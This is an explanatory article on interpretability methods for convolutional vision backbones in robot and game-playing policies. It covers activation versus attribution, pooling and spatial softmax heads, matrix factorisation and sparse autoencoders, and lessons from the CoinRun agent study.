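# Activations and attributions in convolutional vision backbones for robot control

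## What a convolutional backbone passes to a robot's controller

A visuomotor policy is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a robot's camera images and joint readings and returns motor commands. In many such policies, the first stage is a convolutional network, called the backbone, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Everything after the backbone is called the head. Training sets the detectors, so the owner of a working policy has several hundred of them but no list of what they respond to or which ones matter for the robot's movements.

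A detector in a convolutional backbone can be analyzed by its activation, meaning what in the image makes it respond, or by its attribution, meaning how much that response contributes to what the robot does. The two analyses can disagree badly, partly because most policies discard much of what the backbone has computed before it reaches the head.

### From a camera image to a stack of maps

Picture one robot arm over a table, one camera and one red cup. The camera image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and (in the usual design) replaces a negative total with zero. One set of weights is one channel. Its results, kept in the positions where the layer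 computed them, make up the channel's activation map. For channel c at position (i, j):

F_c(i, j) = max(0, b_c + Σ w_c(k, u, v) · X_k(i + u, j + v))

Here X_k is the k-th map of the layer below, or one of the three colour channels if this is the first layer. b_c is the constant, and the sum runs over every map k and every offset (u, v) in the window. The value is large where the pattern under the window matches the weights and zero where it does not match at all.

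The next layer takes these maps as its input and repeats the process, so its channels respond to combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detected. Channels in early layers tend to pick out edges and colours, while a channel in a later layer might respond to the rim of the cup. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. Most methods for studying a backbone amount to slicing that cube in different ways.

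The maps shrink as they pass through the network because some layers move their window by more than one pixel at a time. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network developed for image classification and now standard in robotics. Its four main stages have strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 (*Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, 2026). At a stride of 32, neighbouring cells in the last map are 32 pixels apart in the camera image, so a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes a 7-by-7 grid.

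As the maps shrink, a larger region of the image, called the receptive field, can influence each cell. In *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report that ResNet-18's receptive fields on a 76-pixel image are 43 pixels across at the first stage, 99 at the second, 211 at the third and 435 at the fourth. From the second stage on, the field is wider than the image. These are theoretical limits, and pixels near the edge of a field usually affect the cell much less than those in the middle. Even so, a strong response in the top left cell of the last map does not prove that the cause is in the top left of the image.

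The head turns these maps into an action. Formally a policy π(u | o) gives the probability of an action u, say seven joint torques, given an observation o, here the image and the joint readings. Policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which the robot or game agent learns by trial and reward, often have a second output as well. This is the value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come:

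V(s) = E[Σ γ^t R_t]

where s is the present situation, R_t the reward t steps ahead and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. In the game-playing agents that Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, trained with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the action output and the value output share one backbone. The same channel can then have one effect on the action and quite another on the value estimate.

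The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number inside the network changes and everything else stays fixed. If raising the cup channel's response in one cell by 0.01 raises the torque at the shoulder by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Backpropagation, which computes the weight updates in training, gives the gradient of one output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, so gradients take little compute. An arm with seven torques has seven gradients for each activation, one per torque.

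### Averages, flattened maps and coordinates

The head could in principle take in the maps in any form. Three forms cover most policies.

Global average pooling replaces each activation map with its mean:

y_c = (1 / HW) · Σ F_c(i, j)

for a map of H by W cells. The head gets one number per channel, which reports how much of the pattern is in view. If the cup slides from left to right and the channel responds equally well in both places, the number stays the same. That suits an image classifier, for which a cup is a cup wherever it stands. It is an odd choice for an arm that has to reach for one.

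Averaging does not always remove information about position, however. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from the averaged channels alone. It was right every time, on grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7. In a companion network, they randomly shuffled the order of the averaged channels before the final layer, and accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid fell to about 21%. The first network had encoded position in which channels respond, with one channel for the left side, another for the corner, and so on. It was trained to report location, so the result shows only that position can survive averaging, and a given robot's network may not preserve it. Still, the presence of a pooling layer is not enough to conclude that a policy cannot use position.

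Flattening lays all the cells of all the maps end to end in one long list, which preserves both how strongly each channel responded and where. The first layer of the head then has a separate weight for each combination of channel and position, which makes it large. In a widely used backbone for game agents that Trumpp and colleagues studied, a 64-by-64-pixel image becomes 32 maps of 8 by 8, or 2,048 numbers. Connecting those to 256 units takes more than half a million weights, 84% of all the parameters in the network. Because different weights handle different positions, what the layer learns about a cup on the left may not carry over to a cup on the right. When Trumpp and colleagues replaced flattening with global average pooling, their agents did better on game levels they had not met in training. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)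 traces the difficulty of enlarging such agents to this same connection between the convolutional and fully connected layers.

Spatial softmax is the form that robotics made its own. It turns each activation map into a pair of coordinates. First it converts the map into weights that add up to 1, then it takes the weighted average of the positions:

p_ij = exp(F_ij / T) / Σ exp(F_mn / T)

(x, y) = Σ p_ij · (x_ij, y_ij)

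The sum in the first line runs over all cells (m, n) of the map, and (x_ij, y_ij) is the position of cell (i, j) in the image, commonly on a scale from −1 to 1. A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the strongest cell, and a high T spreads it out. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) let training set the temperature. They wrote that the layer encodes "the 'where' rather than the 'what,'" and argued that coordinates that move with an object are easier to control from than a list of detector strengths.

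A small example shows that the layer keeps a response's position but little of its strength. A row of five cells at positions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 is all zero except for a response of 4 at position 0.5. With T = 1, that cell gets 93% of the weight and the coordinate is 0.46, close to the true position. Average pooling would return 0.8 whichever cell held the response. Doubling the response to 8 also doubles the average, but moves the coordinate only from 0.46 to 0.50. Adding the same amount to all five cells would not change the coordinate.

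The separation is not perfect. If the response is only 1, the coordinate drops to 0.13, because the four cells with no response still hold most of the weight and pull the average towards the middle. A weak response can therefore be mistaken for a central one. Larger maps require stronger responses. At T = 1 and over a background of zeros, a single cell needs a response of about 3.9 to hold half the weight on a 7 by 7 map, and about 9.4 on a 109 by 109 map.

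The same arithmetic gives misleading coordinates in two cases. With no cup in view, the row is all zeros, so every cell gets equal weight and the head receives the centre of the image as the cup's position. With two cups, at −0.5 and 1, the head receives 0.25, where there is no cup. Anyone reading a trained policy's coordinates should therefore check the map behind them before relying on them.

One and the same backbone can feed any of the three. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, started from the last stage of a ResNet-18 on 84-pixel images, which yields 512 maps of 3 by 3. Average pooling gave the head 512 numbers, flattening gave it 4,608 and spatial softmax 64. (Which of them makes for a better robot is a separate matter; the shortest list won on their easier tasks and lost on the most delicate one.)

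The 64 numbers represent 32 points, but there were 512 maps, so the maps must first be reduced to 32. The usual implementation does this with a 1 by 1 convolution, which takes weighted sums of the channels at each position. Each point then corresponds to a mixture of channels rather than a single channel, so the mixture is the natural unit to study. It therefore helps to use the word "feature" for either a channel or a weighted combination of channels, as long as it is treated as a single detector.

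Some heads fall outside this scheme. Wang and colleagues object that averaging is not selective about location and that spatial softmax can produce noisy points. They instead use the arm's pose to compute attention weights over the cells.

### The 2015 policy and its descendants

Spatial softmax for robot control goes back to *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015). Levine, Finn and colleagues trained a two-armed PR2 robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, hook a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Their network remains the clearest example of this design and is small enough to describe completely.

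The policy of Levine and colleagues takes in one colour image and the state of the robot, about 200,000 numbers in all, twenty times a second. The image passes through three convolutional layers with no pooling between them, because pooling discards the locations that the arm needs. The third layer has 32 channels, each with an activation map of 109 by 109. Spatial softmax, with no adjustable temperature, reduces these 380,192 values to 32 points, or 64 numbers. The policy joins them to the joint angles, the pose of the gripper and the velocities of both. Two fully connected layers of 40 units each and a final linear layer then give the torques for the arm's seven joints. The convolutional layers contain 86,000 of the policy's roughly 92,000 parameters. If the maps had been flattened instead, the first 40-unit layer alone would have needed about 15 million weights.

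The policy's internals are attractive to study because everything the head gets from the camera passes through 32 points that can be drawn on the image.

Levine and colleagues tested the design on a simpler task than control, locating a target object from an image after training on about 1,000 images. The version with coordinates was off by 1.3 cm on average. When a learned layer replaced the step from weights to coordinates, the error rose to 2.6 cm. Without the softmax it was 4.8 cm, or 3.7 cm with max pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood) in the early layers. Stronger regularisation, meant to keep the larger networks from memorising their training images, did not help them significantly. These results are good evidence that coordinates suit localisation when data are scarce, but weaker evidence about policies with large datasets or pretrained backbones,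 which the comparison did not include. The design also assumes that each feature is always in view and appears only once, which is not true of the missing cup or the doubled cup. Levine and colleagues called this assumption a drastic simplification.

More than ten years later, the backbone is larger but still outputs coordinates. Many current robots run diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them over a series of steps into a short sequence of actions, guided at each step by the image features. The usual encoder for these policies is a ResNet-18 with spatial softmax, which Chen and colleagues use as the baseline to improve on.

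Wu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, fully describe a policy that runs on a real arm. Each camera has its own ResNet-18, which starts with weights from image classification and has its original average pooling removed. It turns a 224-pixel image into 512 maps of 7 by 7. Spatial softmax at temperature 1 extracts 64 points (128 numbers) from these maps, and a linear layer reduces them to 64 numbers. The policy does this for two successive frames from every camera and adds eight numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Ouyang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction*, use nearly the same front end for simulated assembly, with separate ResNet-18 backbones for a fixed camera and a camera on the hand, and 32 points from each. Their action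 has seven numbers, three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

Not every policy combines a ResNet with spatial softmax, so the design of each one is worth checking. *ObstaDiff* (2026) keeps the spatial softmax but replaces the ResNet with two small networks of four convolutional blocks that read object masks and depth instead of colour. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses a ResNet-18 with spatial softmax in simulation. On the real robot, it uses average pooling instead, which is meant to make the policy more robust to visual variation, and adds a network that has to reconstruct the camera image from the pooled numbers. The simulated and real policies therefore give their controllers different kinds of information, even though they come from one project and share a name. Convolutional networks are also no longer the only kind used in robot vision. Wu and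 colleagues use a vision transformer, a network without this stack of sliding windows, for the part of their system that predicts future images.

### Activation, sensitivity and attribution

For a given policy and camera frame, each channel has an activation, a gradient and an attribution, and these three numbers are often mistaken for one another. Olah and colleagues compared them when discussing how to sort an image classifier's many channels into a few groups. They wrote that the groups should describe the activations if the aim is to show what the network detected, the gradient if the aim is to show what would change the network's behaviour, and the attributions if the aim is to show what caused its present behaviour.

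A channel's activation is its response to an image, which depends on the image and the backbone but not on the head. The channel's sensitivity is the gradient of an output with respect to that activation. Its attribution is the share of the output credited to the channel on a given input.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution as always relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever is being examined. They compare this to the way people assign blame by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and baseline values. In a deep network, the gradient can replace the coefficient, but only as a first approximation.

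A policy of one line is enough to pull the three numbers apart. Suppose the arm moves towards the cup at a speed, in centimetres per second, of

speed = 2 · cup + 0 · grain − 3 · hand

where the three inputs are the averaged responses of a channel that detects cups, one that detects wood grain and one that detects human hands. In the current frame the cup is in view, the wooden table fills most of the picture, and nobody is near. The speed is 1. With zero as the baseline for every channel, the numbers are these:

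| Channel | Activation | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| grain | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| hand | 0 | −3 | 0 |

Only the cup channel accounts for the arm's speed in this frame. The grain channel has the strongest activation but no effect on the speed, so someone who ranked the channels by activation alone would put it first and might conclude that the robot steers by the table. The hand channel is inactive and contributes nothing to this movement, but the speed is more sensitive to it than to any other channel, and a hand in the picture would slow the arm or reverse it.

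Sensitivity and attribution can also rank channels in opposite orders when all the channels are active. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to a total of 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for 10,000, but an extra dollar would add almost ten times as much if invested in the second. Sensitivity measures the effect of that extra dollar, while attribution measures how much each investment contributed to the total. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution, respectively, and other authors use "saliency" for either, so comparing results across papers requires checking the formula each one uses.

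The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline, even in a policy this simple. Suppose we replace the zero baseline with each channel's average over the training frames, which is 0.4 for the cup channel, 0.9 for the grain channel and 0.2 for the hand channel. The baseline speed is then 0.2, which leaves 0.8 to explain. The cup channel contributes 2 · (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2 of this, and the hand channel, which is still at 0, contributes −3 · (0 − 0.2) = 0.6. Most of the credit for the movement now goes to the absence of a hand, although the robot and the frame are the same as before.

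## Choosing a layer and finding the frames that excite its features

The channels of a trained policy are numbered, but the numbers don't indicate what each channel responds to. The easiest way to find out what channel 17 responds to is to run a few thousand frames through the backbone, sort them by the strength of the channel's response and look at the highest-ranked ones. Researchers call these frames, or patches cut from them, dataset examples. The method needs no gradients, and it finds only images that the policy received. The results depend on which frames are used, which layer the responses come from, what counts as one feature and how the frames are sorted.

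### The CoinRun agent

A 2020 study of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun covers all of these choices, so it is a good running example. In CoinRun, a small figure runs and jumps to the right, past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits, to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new layout for each level, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. The agent sees one 64-by-64-pixel colour image at a time, has no memory of earlier images and chooses among nine actions. Because a still image does not show motion, the game draws two small squares in the top left corner whose shades of grey give the figure's horizontal and vertical velocity.

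The agent plays a game, but its network has the same parts as a robot's: a convolutional backbone, then a fully connected head with one output for the action and one for the value. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

### Which frames to collect

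The frames should come from rollouts of the policy, saved exactly as the backbone receives them, after any cropping and resizing. Human demonstrations are a poor substitute because the policy's mistakes lead to scenes that no demonstrator produced. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses closed-loop rollouts, in which each of the robot's actions affects the next image, for this kind of analysis.

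Failed episodes belong in the sample too. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fits its features on both successful and failed episodes. If the recordings contain only successes, a channel that responds to a toppled cup will have no toppled cups among its examples, so it will look inactive or its examples will show whatever excites it second most.

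Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The PR2 policy of Levine and colleagues, described above, ran twenty times a second, so an arm that pauses for ten seconds yields 200 near-copies of one frame, which can fill the top of a ranking. The CoinRun researchers avoided this by sampling a few thousand frames at wide intervals. The same repetition can spoil a test of whether a feature keeps its meaning on new data, since a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, a study of features in self-driving models, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) therefore kept entire driving logs out of the training set for such tests. They also gave a lower score to any set of features from which a classifier could tell which log a frame came from.

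Sampling frames at wide intervals misses short events. A gripper may take only a few frames to close on a cup, and the policy's accuracy matters most in those frames. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* uses key moments in the robot's motion to propose features for study, and frames from those moments could also be added to a sparse sample.

The first step is to confirm that the network under study is the same one that runs on the robot. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared a popular PyTorch copy of an image classifier with the original and found small differences in one normalisation layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour.

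### Which layer to look at

Image classifiers give a rough idea of what to expect at each depth. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, the classifier Gorton later studied, and kept the activations of one random cell per image, avoiding the edges. Early layers responded to textures and simple patterns. Middle layers responded to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to combinations close to the classes themselves. For example, sand and water were separate in a middle layer, but a late layer combined them into something close to the class "sandbar".

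By that pattern, the middle is the place to start. In CoinRun it was also more or less the place to stop. The network has five convolutional layers:

| Layer | Window | Channels | Activation map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7 × 7 | 16 | 64 × 64 | 7 pixels |
| 2a | 5 × 5 | 32 | 32 × 32 | 16 pixels |
| 2b | 5 × 5 | 32 | 32 × 32 | 24 pixels |
| 3a | 5 × 5 | 32 | 16 × 16 | 42 pixels |
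| 4a | 5 × 5 | 32 | 8 × 8 | 78 pixels |

A pooling step that merges each 2-by-2 block of cells follows every layer except 2a. The map sizes assume padding at the borders, so that a convolution does not shrink its input. The receptive field in the last column starts at one pixel, and each convolution or pooling step with a window k cells wide adds (k − 1) · j pixels, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of its input. For layer 2b, that gives 1 + 6 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 24 pixels.

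The researchers could interpret many features in layer 2b but found this much harder in other layers. They explain this by what varies in CoinRun, which rearranges its objects in every level but draws them from a small set of pictures and moves them by a few fixed rules. The early layers can therefore rely on memorised arrangements of coloured pixels, which is what they seemed to contain. The late layers seemed to respond to mixtures of several objects that were hard to decipher. The agent had to learn something general only at the level of whole objects and their locations. Receptive field size may also contribute, since a cell in 3a can draw on two thirds of the frame's width and a cell in 4a on all of it.

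The researchers had also built the network to be readable. They started from IMPALA, a standard design for game agents, removed the shortcut connections that let information skip layers, moved some of the computation from convolutional to fully connected layers, and used smoother pooling. Cutting the convolutional layers from twelve to five seemed to matter most, because it concentrated the features that identified objects in layer 2b instead of spreading them over several layers and mixing them with less readable ones. Someone with a trained ResNet-18 can't make that change without retraining, so they will probably have to search several layers and will find parts of the same function in more than one.

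Motzkus and Bernhard chose their layer by different criteria. They wanted a layer that summarises the whole scene, including inputs other than the camera, and that the model uses to make its decision. They also wanted its activations to form a vector of moderate length, ideally around 256 numbers. They chose the last layer before the module that scores candidate trajectories. Its features are easy to connect to behaviour because the layer is close to the decision. But it has one vector per trajectory and no grid of positions, so they could not cut out a corresponding image patch and had to trace features back to the camera image by other means.

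The spatial grid is worth keeping for a first look at a convolutional backbone. A sensible procedure is to collect dataset examples for a dozen channels in each of several layers, then continue with the layer where the most channels each show one recognisable thing, provided the head gets its information through that layer. The target is a layer late enough to represent whole objects but early enough to keep them separate, and no formula can identify it in advance.

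### Channels, factored directions and sparse codes

A single channel is the simplest unit to inspect. In a layer with 32 channels, you can look at every one, but the last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512. Non-negative matrix factorisation reduces the number of units to inspect by finding groups of channels that respond together.

The first step is to cut the activation maps of all sampled frames into cells, so that each cell gives a row of numbers, one per channel. For layer 2b, 3,000 frames with 1,024 cells each make a table A of about 3 million rows and 32 columns. The second step is to choose a number of directions, say 16, and to look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

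A ≈ W · H, with no negative entry in W or H

Each of the 16 rows of H is a direction, with a weight for every channel. Each row of W belongs to one cell of one frame and lists how much of each direction that cell contains. The usual algorithm starts from random values and improves W and H in turn until the squared error, ‖A − WH‖², stops falling.

Take a layer with three channels, for red, for round outlines and for wood grain, and four cells:

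| Cell | Red | Round | Grain | Amount of direction 1 | Amount of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, dim light | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cup, bright light | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| bare table | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| cup's edge on table | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Two directions reproduce the three channels exactly. Direction 1 is (2, 1, 0), which combines red and round, and direction 2 is (0, 0, 1), which is grain alone. One direction now represents the cup, which previously took two channels, and the cell at the cup's edge is a sum of the cup and table directions. Because no entry can be negative, directions can add up but never cancel, which makes them easier to read as parts of a scene than directions from methods that allow both signs. For a new frame, we keep the directions H fixed and solve for the amount of each direction in each cell, which gives one activation map per direction.

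The method requires activations that are not negative, such as those taken after the step that replaces negative totals with zero. The 32 mixtures that feed a typical spatial softmax can be negative, so it is better to factorise the layer before them or to study the mixtures without factorising them. The researcher also chooses the number of directions, and changing that number, or just the random start, can split or merge features.

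The researchers factorised the activations of layer 2b into 16 directions and could label most of the resulting features from their dataset examples. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, one to the left edges of boxes, and others to the ends of platforms or to walls facing left. Some labels gave alternatives, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one ended in a question mark. Most directions put nearly all their weight on a single channel, so in this small network the factorisation mainly picked out the channels worth looking at. Factorising attributions instead of activations did this even better.

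A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction and looks for more features than the layer has channels. The reason for wanting more is that a channel often responds to several unrelated things, as if the network had packed more features into the layer than it has room for. For the activations x of one cell, the autoencoder learns an encoder E and a table of directions D such that

x ≈ D · z, where z = E(x)

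The code z is longer than x but is mostly zeros. A common way to enforce this sparsity is to keep only the few largest entries and set the rest to zero.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as inputs. Training used ten cells per image, sampled with a preference for strong activations because most cells lie on backgrounds and respond weakly. Some of the learned features detected curves at orientations that no single channel covered. One channel had responded to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a separate detector for each orientation, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton trained for sparser codes, which suggests that it was a flaw of the method rather than a property of the network. Gorton describes the work as a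 very early report, and it offers well-chosen examples rather than a systematic comparison.

A sparse autoencoder can also be wasted effort. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The agent's convolutional layers hold 32 numbers, one per channel, for each square of the board. Sparse autoencoders trained on those numbers produced no readable feature that wasn't already present in a single channel. For features that predicted the agent's next move, the autoencoder's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, was on average 5.9% lower than that of the single channels.

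The Sokoban and CoinRun agents have few channels and narrow worlds, and single channels were a good unit of analysis in both. Recent work on large robot policies that also process language relies on sparse autoencoders instead. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures* uses one dictionary of features for all positions, and many of its features keep one meaning on episodes outside the training set. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* fits a separate autoencoder for each layer and set of tasks, and tests fidelity both on stored activations and in closed loop. The closed-loop test matters because an autoencoder can reproduce most of the activations and still lose something the robot needs.

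For a policy with an ordinary convolutional backbone, it makes sense to start with single channels, to factorise the activations if there are too many channels to look through, and to train a sparse autoencoder if the examples for many channels each show two or three unrelated things.

### Ranking the frames and cutting out the patches

A channel has one response per cell, but ranking whole frames requires one number per frame. The right way to reduce the responses to that number depends on the head.

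If the head uses global average pooling, the mean of each activation map is the right value for ranking frames. A frame with a faint response everywhere may then rank above one with a single strong response, which is correct for this head. If the head flattens the maps, each cell counts separately, so ranking single cells is better, as in the CoinRun study.

Ranking frames by maximum response can be misleading with a spatial softmax, because adding the same amount to every cell leaves the coordinates unchanged. Suppose one row of five cells has one response of 4 and four zeros, while another has one response of 6 and four of 5. The second row has the higher maximum, but at a temperature of 1 its strongest cell gets only 40% of the weight, against 93% in the first row, so the head receives a much vaguer position. Ranking by the weight on the strongest cell, or by its height above the rest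 of the map, puts the first row ahead.

For each cell near the top of the list, the part of the frame to show is the cell's receptive field. In CoinRun's layer 2b, the cell in row i and column j draws on pixel rows 2i − 11 to 2i + 12 and pixel columns 2j − 11 to 2j + 12, counting from zero. For the cell at row 10 and column 20, the patch covers rows 9 to 32 and columns 29 to 52. The CoinRun researchers also limited how many examples could come from one position, so that a single highly active position would not fill the page.

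For a ResNet-18, this crop soon stops being useful, because the receptive field can be larger than the whole image by the second stage. The alternative is to show the entire frame with the strongest cell marked, or a smaller window around that cell, though the cause of the response may lie outside the window.

Ranking frames by activation shows what a feature responds to, while ranking them by attribution shows where that response most affects the network's output. The two lists can be very different, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) demonstrates for the filters of image classifiers.

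### One channel, two meanings

Some things always appear in the same part of a robot's camera image, whereas internet photographs show objects such as cups in every part of the picture. If the camera is bolted above the table, the base of the arm is always at the same edge of the image, and if it is mounted on the wrist, the gripper's fingers are always in the same spot. Similarly, in CoinRun the agent is always in the centre and the squares that show its velocity are always in the top left corner.

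A network can use one channel for two purposes if they arise in different places, because a head with separate weights for each position can distinguish them. One feature in layer 2b responded strongly both to coins and to the horizontal velocity square when it was white, which happens when the figure runs right at full speed. An ordinary ranking pools all positions, so its top examples might show only coins, only white squares, or a confusing mixture of the two. The factorisation does not prevent this, because cutting the maps into cells discards each cell's position.

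The CoinRun researchers addressed this by ranking frames separately at each position. For each cell of the map, they found the frame with the strongest response in that cell and placed its patch at the corresponding place in a new picture, limiting how often the same frame could be used. Where even the best frame gave only a weak response, they made the patch transparent. The result is a mosaic with the same layout as a game frame. For the coin feature, white squares appear in the top left corner and coins on the right, while most of the left half is transparent because coins never appear there.

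On a robot, the same mosaic would reveal a channel that detects the rim of the cup in the middle of the table and the edge of the gripper at the bottom of the image. Such channels are most likely in policies that flatten their feature maps. Average pooling would add the two responses together, and spatial softmax would return a point between them, so training is less likely to produce such a channel with those heads. The check is still easy to run with any of these heads, because the mosaic needs only a second pass through stored activations and no new rollouts. However, a sample of a few thousand frames may leave some positions without a good example.

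### Varied training and readable features

Some trained networks have no features that a person can interpret, whichever layer and ranking method are used. The CoinRun researchers trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels instead of an endless supply, and it completed nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

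This and the success of layer 2b led the researchers to what they call the diversity hypothesis. It holds that readable features for one kind of thing, such as whole objects, form only if the training data varies in that kind of thing, and that such variety is usually enough. Variety is plausibly necessary because without it a network can do just as well by memorising, and memorised features need not correspond to anything a person would name. The researchers are less sure that variety is enough, since a feature must also be useful for the task before training will produce it.

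They tested the idea with agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged the features of each agent by whether they picked out the same objects consistently and whether their effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives the averages, over two agents for levels completed and over all four ratings for readable features:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
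|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The features' readability hardly changes up to 1,000 training levels, then climbs steeply and levels off at 30,000. These averages come from rough ratings. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%.

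The raters did not see how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. The researchers call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Even so, guessing alone probably doesn't explain a rise from about one feature in five to more than four in five. It is less clear that diversity itself is the cause. Agents trained on more levels also did better on new ones, and the researchers suspect that this ability to generalise links diversity to readable features.

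If the pattern carries over to robots, a policy trained with one table, one cup and one lighting set-up will be hard to interpret, and its features may respond to the grain of that table. Many robot backbones start from weights trained on varied photographs, which may reduce the problem, but the CoinRun experiment does not test that case.

### What the top of the ranking leaves out

Dataset examples are selected for extreme activations. One of the CoinRun researchers later pointed out that this had distorted a label in their study. All the examples for the feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained buzzsaws, but during play the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw in view.

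A channel's top-ranked frames can all contain a buzzsaw even if the buzzsaw adds little to its response. Suppose a channel responds with 1.0 to a platform and with an extra 0.3 if a buzzsaw is next to it. Among 1,000 frames with a platform, 50 also have a buzzsaw. Those 50 rank first, so anyone who looks at the top nine frames, or even the top forty, will call the channel a buzzsaw detector. But those 50 frames account for only about 6% of the channel's total response, and nearly all of the rest comes from platforms alone.

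Measurements on image classifiers suggest that channels commonly have most of their effect on images other than those that excite them most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each image of a large test set. The 15 images that excited a channel most, the number one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth of all images for 31% and the top half for 77%. Images in the top tenth therefore had about three times the average effect.

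The lower responses were often to something else. One channel in the last stage responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels channels automatically, produced labels that fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things. Labels for simple properties such as colour held up better than labels for objects. A robot's channel could be an exception. A detector for human hands may respond in one frame in a thousand and stop the arm each time, in which case the top-ranked frames would show nearly all of its behaviour, but this has to be established for each channel.

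Sampling from a channel's entire range of responses guards against labelling it from its strongest examples alone. Gorton divides the range between zero and the strongest response into ten equal intervals and picks examples at random within each. For a robot's cup channel, this would give ten rows of patches, from barely active to fully active. If the cups gradually become smaller, blurred or half hidden as the response weakens, the label holds. If red sleeves replace them around the middle of the range, the channel needs another label or needs to be split. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) opens with a classifier that had learned a known bias, which was visible in examples from the middle of the range but not in the strongest ones.

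In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a single channel of InceptionV1 more carefully. They drew more than 800 patches from evenly spaced intervals of activation. Cammarata sorted the patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into those with a curve in the channel's preferred orientation, an imperfect version of one, a curve in the wrong orientation, or no curve. Hiding the activations matters because someone who already believes the channel detects curves is likely to see them in patches that activated it strongly. The labels matched the activations well, with clear curves at strong activations and imperfect ones at weaker activations.

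Equal intervals do create a distortion of their own, since they give a rare strong response as much space on the page as thousands of weak ones. The curve channel responded at all in only 11% of cases, and mostly very weakly. To weigh the intervals, Cammarata and colleagues used each one's contribution to the average response:

share of an interval = (fraction of patches in it × their mean activation) / mean activation over all patches

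By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the channel's output. This is probably an underestimate, because when the researchers traced the responses back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many patches that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

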